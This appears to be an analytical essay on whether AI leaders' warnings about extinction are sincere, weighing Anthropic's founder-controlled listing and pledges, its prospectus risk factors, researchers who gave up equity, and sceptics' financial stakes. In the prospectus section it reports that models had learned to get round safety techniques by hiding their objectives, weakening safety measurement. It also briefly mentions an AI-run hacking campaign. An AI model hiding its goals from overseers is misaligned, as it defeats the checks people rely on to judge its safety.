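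The founders gave up no control in the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Founder LLC holds the share, and each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it. Any four founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Sataua notes that a founder keeps this vote as long as they hold 2% of the shares they had at the listing, so they could give away 98% of those shares without losing it.

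The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the company's board. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

Amodei wrote in the January essay that those at the front of AI's boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". The founders have promised to give away their wealth but have kept most of their power. Anthropic says the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and it warned investors that the founders' decisions might conflict with the company's financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This arrangement would appeal to someone who feared that ordinary shareholders would demand faster launches, but also to someone who simply liked being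 in charge.

### The record of giving pledges

The founders' promise resembles the Giving Pledge, which began in 2010 and which Altman and Moskovitz signed. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a report by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that of 22 American signers who had died, eight had met the pledge by giving away at least half their wealth. Among the 57 individuals and couples who signed in the first year, it found only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, who had done so.

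The same researchers found that 32 of those first 57 were still billionaires, and that their combined wealth had grown by 283% since they signed, or about 9% a year, after whatever they gave away. A large fortune can easily grow faster than its owner gives it away. Signers can reply that they promised to give by the time they die, so a living billionaire has not broken the pledge. Most of what the early signers gave went to private foundations, many of which their families run.

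Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He thinks AI donors may give more quickly because they see both extreme danger and great promise in the technology. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, also expects them to give quickly, though he has an interest in saying so because Anthropic is a partner of his firm.

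Eight of the 22 dead signers kept their word. If the Anthropic founders did so at the same rate, we would expect them to give about $41 billion of the $112 billion. This is only a rough starting point, because the sample is tiny and people who fall short often still give a good deal. The founders' pledge is also stricter than the Giving Pledge, at 80% instead of half.

Evidence about these seven in particular will come soon. Their agreements with the underwriters restrict sales for up to a year from 18 November, but Tangermann reports that they can sell up to 29% of their holdings after Anthropic publishes its results for the first quarter of 2027. At $83 a share, that is about $5.8 billion each. By Amodei's own timetable, the swarm he worried about in September could exist before the restrictions end. A founder who believed that and cared about reducing the danger would want to give the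 first $5.8 billion quickly.

### A warning written for investors

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would describe the risk of ending civilisation. The prospectus included it among about 94 pages of risks. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people worry about this even "within our organization". The company added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

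American law treats this document differently from an essay. Shareholders can sue the company, its directors and the executives who signed the prospectus if it contains a false statement about something important or leaves out something investors needed to know. Companies rarely get into trouble for warning too much. A company that thought extinction was a fantasy might still warn of it to protect itself from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of belief.

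The factual statements are better evidence, because Anthropic could face legal action if they were false. It told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. It also said that the models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are safe "may decline as a result". These statements largely match Amodei's public argument in September that AI is starting to outrun the people who build it.

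Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic played the danger down. In his Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Michael Hiltzik found the warnings remarkable and thought the company was telling investors that it would be playing with fire. David Hsu of the Wharton School said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that this was "not an ordinary technology risk". In the same article, Jay Ritter, who studies stock listings at the University of Florida, pointed out that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

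Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, reached the opposite conclusion from Hiltzik. He thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, mentioned existential risk only briefly, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". A commentary in Fortune criticized the filing for devoting 69,800 words to risks to investors and few to risks to everyone else.

Much of the risk section concerns competition, lawsuits, the Pentagon and other dangers to the business, so its length doesn't settle this. Comparing the section with what the same people write elsewhere is more useful, and the comparison favours Mowshowitz. In one passage that Hiltzik quotes, Anthropic says AI could pose existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", a condition that makes the danger sound like the result of other companies' carelessness. In his September essay, Amodei described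 safety incidents at Anthropic and asked the whole industry to slow down. But a prospectus is meant to describe threats to an investment, so a lawyer would have left out much of the essay whatever Amodei believed.

The two documents are hardest to reconcile on recursive self-improvement. In September Amodei wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes it the core of the business plan in its prospectus and tells investors that the company will lose to its rivals without it. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei could hold all three positions if he thinks the process is dangerous, expects competitors to pursue it, and wants a law that stops everyone at once. Until such a law exists, however, investors are funding work that he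 wants lawmakers to restrain.

### The case for sincerity

Amodei's concern about AI risk predates his company. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely cited paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. Kaplan remembers that when they were both doctoral students, they discussed which charities did the most good. Kaplan told that story in 2025, after both men had become rich, so it is weaker evidence than the paper, which Amodei co-wrote years before he had an AI company to promote.

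Several commentators accept that the concern is sincere. Alberto took the September essay at face value, partly because he thought readers could find its weaknesses without questioning its author's honesty. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejected the idea that the January essay was meant to protect Anthropic's market position, and saw "a genuine obligation" to describe what was coming.

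Anthropic also gave up business when it refused to allow the US military every lawful use of its models, because those uses would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the label. Few acts by an AI company have been costlier, and a company interested only in revenue would probably have signed. The refusal shows that Anthropic will lose business over a principle, but because it concerned surveillance and weapons, it doesn't show how much the company fears extinction.

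Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, at many points for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check this, because published accounts don't show the sales a company gave up.

Amodei's medical hopes help to explain why he builds AI despite his worries. He expects it to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself has survived an early cancer. In Jones's model, a fairly cautious person should refuse a risk of the size Amodei estimates if AI only made people richer, but accept it if AI also made lives much longer. His warnings and his work can therefore be consistent, although he would be accepting the risk on behalf of billions of other people.

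Amodei rejects this kind of calculation. In his November essay he called it fundamentally wrong to picture AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how people build the technology. That is a reasonable point about the whole industry, but it is also a convenient one for a founder to make.

### Marketing before a listing

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, told reporters in June that both companies' talk of a slowdown struck him as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm public hostility to AI. The proposals required little of the companies when they made them, which supports his reading. Anthropic's June plan depended on every competitor pausing too, and both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks. They also offered free developer tools in the same two weeks that they warned about AI and applied to list their shares.

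The Associated Press reported similar suspicions in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as the military use of AI. Quartz had written in January that Amodei's essay also read as a "positioning statement". Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

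Mowshowitz found Anthropic's warnings milder in the document that investors read than elsewhere, which counts against the theory that they were mainly a sales pitch to investors. It is weaker evidence against the theory that the warnings were meant for voters, recruits and politicians, whose goodwill also matters to a company that wants to sell shares. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology industry, told The Straits Times in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* that AI differs from earlier technologies because its makers call it both world-changing and dangerous, whereas companies in the dot-com boom could promise "big, safe growth". Investors who wanted safe growth had good reason to dislike the warnings, but enough others bought the shares for Anthropic to price them above its price range.

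### Rules that would suit Anthropic

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture assumes that the warnings are meant for regulators, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. They can now also cite Amodei's November essay, which proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace of progress. Anthropic had already taken voluntary first steps towards meeting these principles, so it would have a head start in complying with such a law. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

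Critics can also point to Amodei's statement in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company near the front of a race has an obvious interest in an agreement that fixes everyone's speed. Chinese officials drew a similar conclusion, and Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

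The details fit regulatory capture less well. Limits on the most advanced systems would bind Anthropic and OpenAI before smaller rivals and could let slower companies catch up. Anthropic also accepted embedded evaluators, who would see its mistakes from the inside, before any law required it to. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had pressed for well-considered regulation even when this got it accused of regulatory capture. He had testified to the Senate in favour of regulation in July 2023, more than three years before the listing. That testimony would also fit a long-term plan for capture, but in 2023 few people could have known which rules would favour a company as young as Anthropic.

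The public record of the November proposal is too short to show whether Anthropic will lobby to soften the parts that bind itself.

### Racing despite belief

On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, critics published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 declaration on extinction, organised the statement. The signers accepted that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but accused it of racing to build that AI first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's policy change in February, which dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By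 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

This criticism doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. If he sincerely believes that self-improving AI could be catastrophic, his company's attempt to build it is more alarming, because he understands the danger. The policy change is the signers' best evidence. A commitment to pause even if rivals did not would have been a costly signal, but Anthropic removed it in the month it raised $30 billion and replaced part of it with promises that depend on what its rivals do.

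Amodei's November essay answers the charge in general terms. He says Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means showing that careful practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them, rather than building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. The embedded evaluators are a recent example, since OpenAI promised to admit them soon after Anthropic did. The public alarm that September could also explain OpenAI's decision.

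Amodei concedes that the strategy has a drawback, because it works better when Anthropic leads, and a leader speeds up the whole field. The net effect depends on how much other companies reduce the risk by imitating Anthropic's practices and how much the extra competition raises it, and nobody has measured either. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and imitation cuts it by a tenth, to 18%. If competition then raises the risk by a tenth, it ends at 19.8%, and Anthropic has made the world slightly safer. If competition raises it by an eighth instead, the risk ends at 20.25%, and Anthropic has made the world slightly more dangerous. Because the difference is so small, Amodei and the signers could agree about almost everything else and still disagree about whether Anthropic reduces the risk.

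Amodei also argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states would carry on and people would lose AI's benefits. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", meaning if Anthropic concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders could hold him to this only if they knew beforehand what evidence would change his mind. OpenAI told the Associated Press in September that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which went further than Amodei's plan had asked any company to go.

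## People who gave up AI equity

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their shares later. A few researchers have already risked or given up AI equity, which looks like better evidence that they fear the technology. Whether doing so is a costly signal depends on how much the person expected to lose when they decided, because that expected loss is what would have deterred someone without the fear. The actual loss can be very different.

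| Person | Act | Expected loss at the time | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Left Google and began warning about AI | Little, since he was retiring | Little |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, spring 2024 | Refused OpenAI's exit agreement | About 85% of his family's wealth | Probably little or nothing |
| Dan Hendrycks, July 2024 | Gave up his stake in Gray Swan, a safety start-up | Any future gains from a new company | The stake, of unknown value |
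| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Left Anthropic before any of his shares vested | His whole Anthropic grant | The whole grant, of unknown value |
| Drake Thomas, September 2026 | Said he would give up his equity for a better chance of survival | Nothing | Nothing |

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in spring 2024. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* reports that he said he had lost confidence that its leaders would behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI. OpenAI expected departing staff to sign an exit agreement, which the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper obtained. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Piper wrote that it barred people from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from admitting that the agreement existed.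 Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

Kokotajlo refused and gave up his equity. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, he wrote that the equity was hard to value but was probably "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". When asked, he confirmed that the family had $15 left for every $85 he had given up. If the equity was worth $2 million, they would have kept about $350,000.

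He wrote of "the equity I gave up", so he seems to have thought it was gone. Even if he had doubted that OpenAI would carry out the threat, he would still have been taking a serious risk. For someone with logarithmic utility, a 10% chance of losing 85% of their wealth is as bad as losing 17% for certain, and a 50% chance is as bad as losing 61%.

After Vox published its report, Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. He promised that people would keep their vested equity whether or not they signed. If OpenAI kept that promise, Kokotajlo lost little, although OpenAI controlled the events at which former staff could sell. The policy change doesn't weaken the evidence of his beliefs, because he made his choice expecting to lose the money.

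His refusal to sign fits the definition of a costly signal better than any of the billionaires' gifts. Other people who left OpenAI did sign, which provides a comparison group. Fear of AI also makes refusing a smaller sacrifice, as the definition requires, because money is worth less to someone who thinks they may not live to spend it.

Kokotajlo said he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. His refusal is evidence that he distrusted the company and thought its conduct would matter a great deal. It is weaker evidence that he thought extinction was likely, because someone who thought extinction very unlikely but feared that OpenAI would use AGI to seize power would have had the same reason to refuse.

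Kokotajlo may also have protected his career. One LessWrong commenter argued that anyone bound not to criticise a leading AI company should probably not hold a senior post in AI safety or policy. Kokotajlo did become a prominent campaigner, and in September 2026 he warned about AI companies on Joe Rogan's podcast. But if he had lost $2 million, he would have had to earn an extra $200,000 a year for ten years in a new career to make up for it. He also told the forum that he was "a bit scared of media attention", which makes it less likely that he was planning a public career.

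simeon_c suggested that AI safety donors reimburse Kokotajlo in part, to encourage others to refuse such agreements. The idea has a drawback for anyone using these refusals as evidence. If donors reliably covered the loss, people with only a mild dislike of their old employer could afford to refuse too. More people would be free to speak, but each refusal would reveal less about what they believed.

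Another commenter asked whether Kokotajlo might have done more good by keeping the money and giving it away than by keeping his freedom to speak. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the sacrifice was worth it. An equally worried colleague could have signed, sold the shares and funded safety research, which is roughly Tallinn's policy. So we can't infer that those who signed were unconcerned.

### Dan Hendrycks and the stake in Gray Swan

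Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm helped draft SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Musk supported. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for finding risks in AI models. On 19 July 2024, three days after Gray Swan's public launch, Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication, called his two roles a possible conflict of interest because the bill would create demand for such tools. Fortune (2024) reports that other critics made the same charge.

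Six days later Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it took no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor. It did not say whether he would sell the shares, give them away or return them to the company. If he sold them, he may have given up only their future growth.

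Hendrycks's divestment is good evidence against the accusation that he backed the bill to enrich himself through Gray Swan, because he kept campaigning for it after giving up the shares, until Governor Newsom vetoed it. But anyone who cared more about passing the bill than about keeping the shares would have done the same, whether they feared extinction or just wanted companies to test their products.

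David Sacks has made a similar sacrifice while holding nearly opposite views. He says he had to sell his holdings in xAI and the chip start-up Groq because of his government post, and that xAI's value then rose sharply, according to Finviz. He called the Groq stake small. People give up stakes to keep positions of influence, whether they fear AI or think the fear is exaggerated.

Hendrycks may have made a larger sacrifice earlier by turning down equity in xAI, which he advises on safety. The blog Astral Codex Ten first reported that he had given away about $20 million of AI equity, then corrected this in a footnote. His Gray Swan shares were worth far less, but he says he turned down $20 million of xAI equity. He told TIME that xAI paid him $1 a year and that he held no shares in it, to avoid conflicts of interest.

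The figure comes from his own account, but if it is right, his refusal is stronger evidence than the Gray Swan divestment, because he turned down the shares before anyone had accused him of anything. He was also 28 and running a nonprofit, so $20 million would presumably have changed his life far more than another $60 billion would change Altman's. The refusal also helped his main work, though, since a campaigner for AI regulation is more persuasive without a fortune in AI shares.

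### Geoffrey Hinton's retirement from Google

Hinton left Google in May 2023, ten years after it bought his neural-network start-up for $44 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, says that he left specifically so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. But Hinton told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving anyway, but timed his exit so that he could talk to The New York Times on 1 May.

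By that account, Hinton gave up almost nothing by leaving. An employee who retires after a decade has normally earned most of their shares already. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) assumed the same of earlier researchers, particularly those from Google, who had resigned over safety. So his exit does not count as a costly signal, though many people remember it as a sacrifice.

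His warning is credible for other reasons. He had spent his career developing the technology, and he said publicly that he had been wrong to think general AI was decades away. He praised Google as a "proper steward" of AI, which suggests that he was not acting on a grudge. He also corrected the flattering story about his departure. We might believe such a witness because he has little to gain, rather than because he gave something up.

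Hinton has talked about equity mainly as an influence on other people. He told Fortune (June 2026) that someone with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would build a huge computer and keep going, whereas someone who cared about humanity's future would try many approaches, hoping to develop "better beings".

Yet he told Zhao that without him AI would have arrived only a week or two later, "so I don't feel that guilty". Founders also argue that someone else would have built the technology anyway. This argument may hold better for one scientist among many than for a company that employs thousands and raises billions.

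### Jacob Coxon's unvested shares

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. Staff must stay six months before they can keep any of their equity, so he left with none, according to Axios. He told the site that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

He has not said how much the grant was worth. Suppose it was $4 million, vesting evenly over four years, with the first shares due after the six-month wait. If he had worked until early November, he would have received $500,000 in shares just before the company's stock listing. Someone who wanted only publicity could have waited, taken the shares and posted the same warning, so his timing is better evidence of sincerity than the resignation itself.

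Leaving empty-handed gave Coxon credibility, and someone who hoped to become a well-known campaigner might have thought that worth $500,000. But he had little reason to expect fame. His post passed 100 million views within days, far more than similar posts before it. Jan Leike's 2024 post criticising OpenAI's safety culture drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team, drew about 1 million when he resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril".

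Lichtenberg thinks much of the difference was timing, since the public had turned against data centres that year and Evan Hubinger quickly backed Coxon's account. He also points out that a warning can spread because people keep seeing it repeated, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence of whether he was right. It is also poor evidence that he wanted attention, because he couldn't have foreseen how large the audience would be.

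Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, where he spent most of his three years in the industry. This probably made it easier for him to leave Anthropic with nothing. It also gave him a reason to keep quiet about OpenAI, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and called for agreements to slow them down. He also said that many of OpenAI's staff had failed to grasp the danger, which he would hardly have done if he had been trying to help OpenAI by damaging its rival before the listing.

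His sacrifice is evidence about his beliefs, and it doesn't show that Anthropic had done anything wrong. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected the race to force it to cut corners later. He also thought some colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was excessive.

### Drake Thomas's offer

In the week Coxon resigned, Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, posted that he would immediately "burn my equity to the ground" if that made people 1% likelier to survive. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* quoted the post as a sign of alarm inside the companies. Thomas may well have meant it, but nobody can offer him that trade, so the post committed him to nothing.

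Even if he could make the trade, accepting it would reveal little about his p(doom). Jones's figures put a year of life at about $250,000, so 40 years are worth $10 million, and a 1-percentage-point better chance of living them is worth $100,000. If Thomas has $5 million of equity, the trade would be worthwhile for him as long as he cared about 50 people, including himself, as much as an average American cares about their own life. A one-point improvement would save 80 million lives on average. Almost anyone who thought the risk was at least 1% should therefore accept, so accepting wouldn't show whether a person puts the risk at 2% or 50%.

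The trades Thomas can make are much worse. If spending $1 billion on safety reduced the risk by 0.2 percentage points, as in one of the examples about Moskovitz, $5 million would reduce it by 0.001 points, a thousandth of the improvement he asked for, so he could decline to donate without contradicting his post.

To make the statement testable, Thomas would have to replace the 1% with something he can buy. He could name a share of his equity, a recipient and a date, and put the shares beyond his control. Anthropic's matching programme gave him a convenient opportunity, because it covered pledges made before 30 September, about three weeks after his post. If he published the size of his pledge, outsiders could check in 2027, once most staff can transfer their shares, whether the charity had received it. The fraction of his equity he gave away would be evidence of how much he cares about the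 risk, and his choice of charity would be better evidence of what he fears.

### Worried people who stay

The day after Coxon left Anthropic, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, according to Axios. Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), has fears similar to Coxon's. He wrote that if companies build superintelligence without better methods, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die".

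Hubinger also stayed at Anthropic, though he said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Two of his colleagues supported Coxon's account, which one of them, Joe Benton, called "broadly accurate". Their jobs and shares give them a reason to stay whatever they believe. They may also think they reduce the danger more by working on safety inside the company than by leaving it to people who worry less.

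Hendrycks gave a similar reason for advising xAI. He told TIME that Musk's resources would probably make it a leading company, so he would rather help to make its systems as safe as possible. Coxon also did not tell everyone to resign. In his thread, published in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he urged researchers at the AI laboratories to stop telling themselves that it was "happening anyway" and to use the moment to demand different conditions, which some of them would have to stay on staff to do.

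An observer can therefore infer much more from a costly departure than from a decision to stay. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees fear an AI catastrophe, and only 15 employees, all from that group, resign with a public warning. Learning that someone resigned this way raises the probability that they are worried from 30% to 100%, while learning that someone stayed lowers it only to 29% (285 of the remaining 985).

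Those 15 are also a poor sample of the worried 300. A larger share of them probably have savings, can easily find other work, have no children to support, or distrust their managers. Their p(doom) may be no higher than their colleagues'.

El Observador counts 12 people who left OpenAI or Anthropic with public warnings, beginning with the group that founded Anthropic. Eight of them left OpenAI in 2024, which suggests many were reacting to events at one company. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon. She objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and to lethal weapons that act without human approval, and someone could hold both objections without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

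In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). It is hard to tell how much of this was due to concern about safety without the departure rate for OpenAI's other teams, because researchers in a fast-growing industry change jobs often and rivals were offering a lot of money.

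Under OpenAI's exit agreement until May 2024, people who left could lose their equity by criticising the company, so such lists may also miss some who shared Kokotajlo's fears but signed and said nothing. El Observador leaves out Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, because neither publicly gave safety as a reason for leaving. When someone left OpenAI quietly in those years, outsiders usually can't tell whether they had no complaint or had agreed not to make one.

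## People who dismiss extinction risk, and their stakes

Jacob Coxon's warning cost him his Anthropic shares. People who dismiss extinction risk rarely lose anything by doing so, and several of the best known would lose money if governments acted on the warnings. Anyone who doubts Dario Amodei or Sam Altman because of their stakes has the same reason to question Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun.

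| Person | What he runs or owns | His position on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Runs Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and holds about 3.6% of it | "0% chance" that the world ends by 2030 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Runs Meta, with about 13% of the shares and most of the votes | Once called the fear "more hysterical" than valid, and now opposes a slowdown |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, which has billions of dollars in AI start-ups | The idea is a "category error" |
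| Yann LeCun | Co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, an AI start-up | Today's AI models are not close to uncontrollable superintelligence |

A stake makes a reassurance less informative, though not necessarily false. Suppose an observer thinks an executive is equally likely to be privately worried or unworried, and that an unworried executive would publicly dismiss the danger 90% of the time. If a worried executive with no stake would do so 10% of the time, a dismissal raises the chance that the speaker is really unworried from 50% to 90%. If a worried executive with a large stake would do so 60% of the time, a dismissal raises the chance only to 60%. These percentages are invented, but a dismissal is weaker evidence whenever a stake gives worried people a reason to sound calm.

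### What Huang, Zuckerberg and LeCun say

Huang gave his 0% figure to CBS in September 2026, according to Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). He accepted that AI safety concerns were legitimate, but thought that engineers should deal with them and that existing laws were enough to hold companies responsible. His figure covers only the years to 2030, so it doesn't show what he thinks about 2050.

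The same week, he told the podcaster Ezra Klein that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of societal collapse was "not grounded on science", as Scribner reported in *Enough predictions* (2026). Hinton had already called such estimates a "wild guess". But no research supports a figure of zero either, and it takes more evidence to rule out a disaster than to call it possible.

A slowdown in AI would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Huang's declared holding is 870.6 million shares, including 58.7 million owned by his family foundation, according to IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang's Fortune Falls $44B* (2026). Each $10 fall in the share price costs him and his family about $8 billion. That is probably a weaker reason to play down the danger than it sounds, because he was still worth about $133 billion at the start of December. If losing $8 billion would hardly change Jaan Tallinn's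 life, it would change Huang's even less. Huang's attachment to Nvidia, which he co-founded in 1993, may sway him more than the money does.

Huang has argued that his stake makes him careful, because Nvidia's value would suffer if people deployed AI unsafely, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*. This is a fair point about ordinary accidents, which could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and strict new laws, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because there would be no share price left to protect.

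He also told CBS that executives who warn about the risk "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He said he didn't know what those reasons were, but suggested that the executives wanted relief from existing laws, which he did not name. The charge has some basis, because a coordinated slowdown might need an exemption from competition law. But Anthropic, in its July 2026 statement of policy aims, asked for independent testing, civil penalties and a government power to block dangerous models, all of which would add to its legal burdens.

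Zuckerberg has long been sceptical of extinction risk. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings about AI, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical". In April 2024 he made a narrower claim, that nothing the industry would build in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. In a July 2025 essay on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that the technology would raise new safety concerns.

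The 2014 meeting is useful evidence because it was private. It shows that Zuckerberg had a business reason to want less talk of danger, but not that he secretly believed in the danger. His recent signature on the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" is weaker evidence because nobody can enforce the accord, so he could sign it whatever he believed. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026) describes it as a voluntary pact under which companies police themselves, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

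LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, left Meta at the end of 2025 after 12 years and started Advanced Machine Intelligence. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves instead of predicting the next word. He has long accused AI companies of using fear to capture regulators. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported a hacking campaign run largely by AI, he told a worried US senator that he was "being played" by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence.

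LeCun's company gains if investors believe that chatbots are a dead end, and the same belief makes extinction caused by chatbots seem unlikely. But he was making both arguments years before he had a start-up to promote, so his views probably shaped the company. His time at Meta is a better reason for suspicion, since Meta gave its models away and limits on open release would have hurt it. But he left while Meta was spending heavily on the kind of model he doubts, and someone merely repeating an employer's line would have had little reason to leave. His departure is good evidence that he thinks language models will fall short, but much weaker evidence about whether he thinks a successful world model could be dangerous. On that question, he has argued that engineers can keep such systems under control with fixed objectives and guardrails.

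### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen has made the fullest argument that money explains the warnings. His June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), applied the Prohibition-era pattern of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin's *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023).

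In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if new rules created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He argues that the bootleggers usually win because the Baptists are naive about how laws get written. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says those banks are now much bigger.

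This argument is about regulation and doesn't address the probability of extinction. Andreessen recognises this and says it isn't enough to question people's motives. He then argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that it has no goals, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

He quotes John von Neumann's remark that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin, and suggests that AI's builders warn about it to sound important. He advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words". He also says that professional AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". The writer Alan Jacobs points out that one of the essay's links, offered as an example of people paid to attack AI, leads to a Stanford project that found many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

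The Prohibition story leaves out the brewers, who campaigned against the alcohol ban because it would ruin them. Investors in AI start-ups are in a similar position. Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and LM Arena, which ranks AI models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Strict rules could hurt these start-ups more than they would hurt OpenAI or Google. A critic at the technology blog Disconnect read the essay as a sales pitch from a firm that had promoted cryptocurrency and needed a new story after that market collapsed.

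Andreessen could reply that his actions match his words. He says AI is safe and valuable, invests in it and campaigns against restricting it, while the heads of the AI laboratories say it might kill everyone and build it anyway. But an investor who privately put the risk at 10%, and was willing to accept it, could invest and campaign in the same way. Comparing people's actions with their words therefore reveals an inconsistency only in those who admit to being worried.

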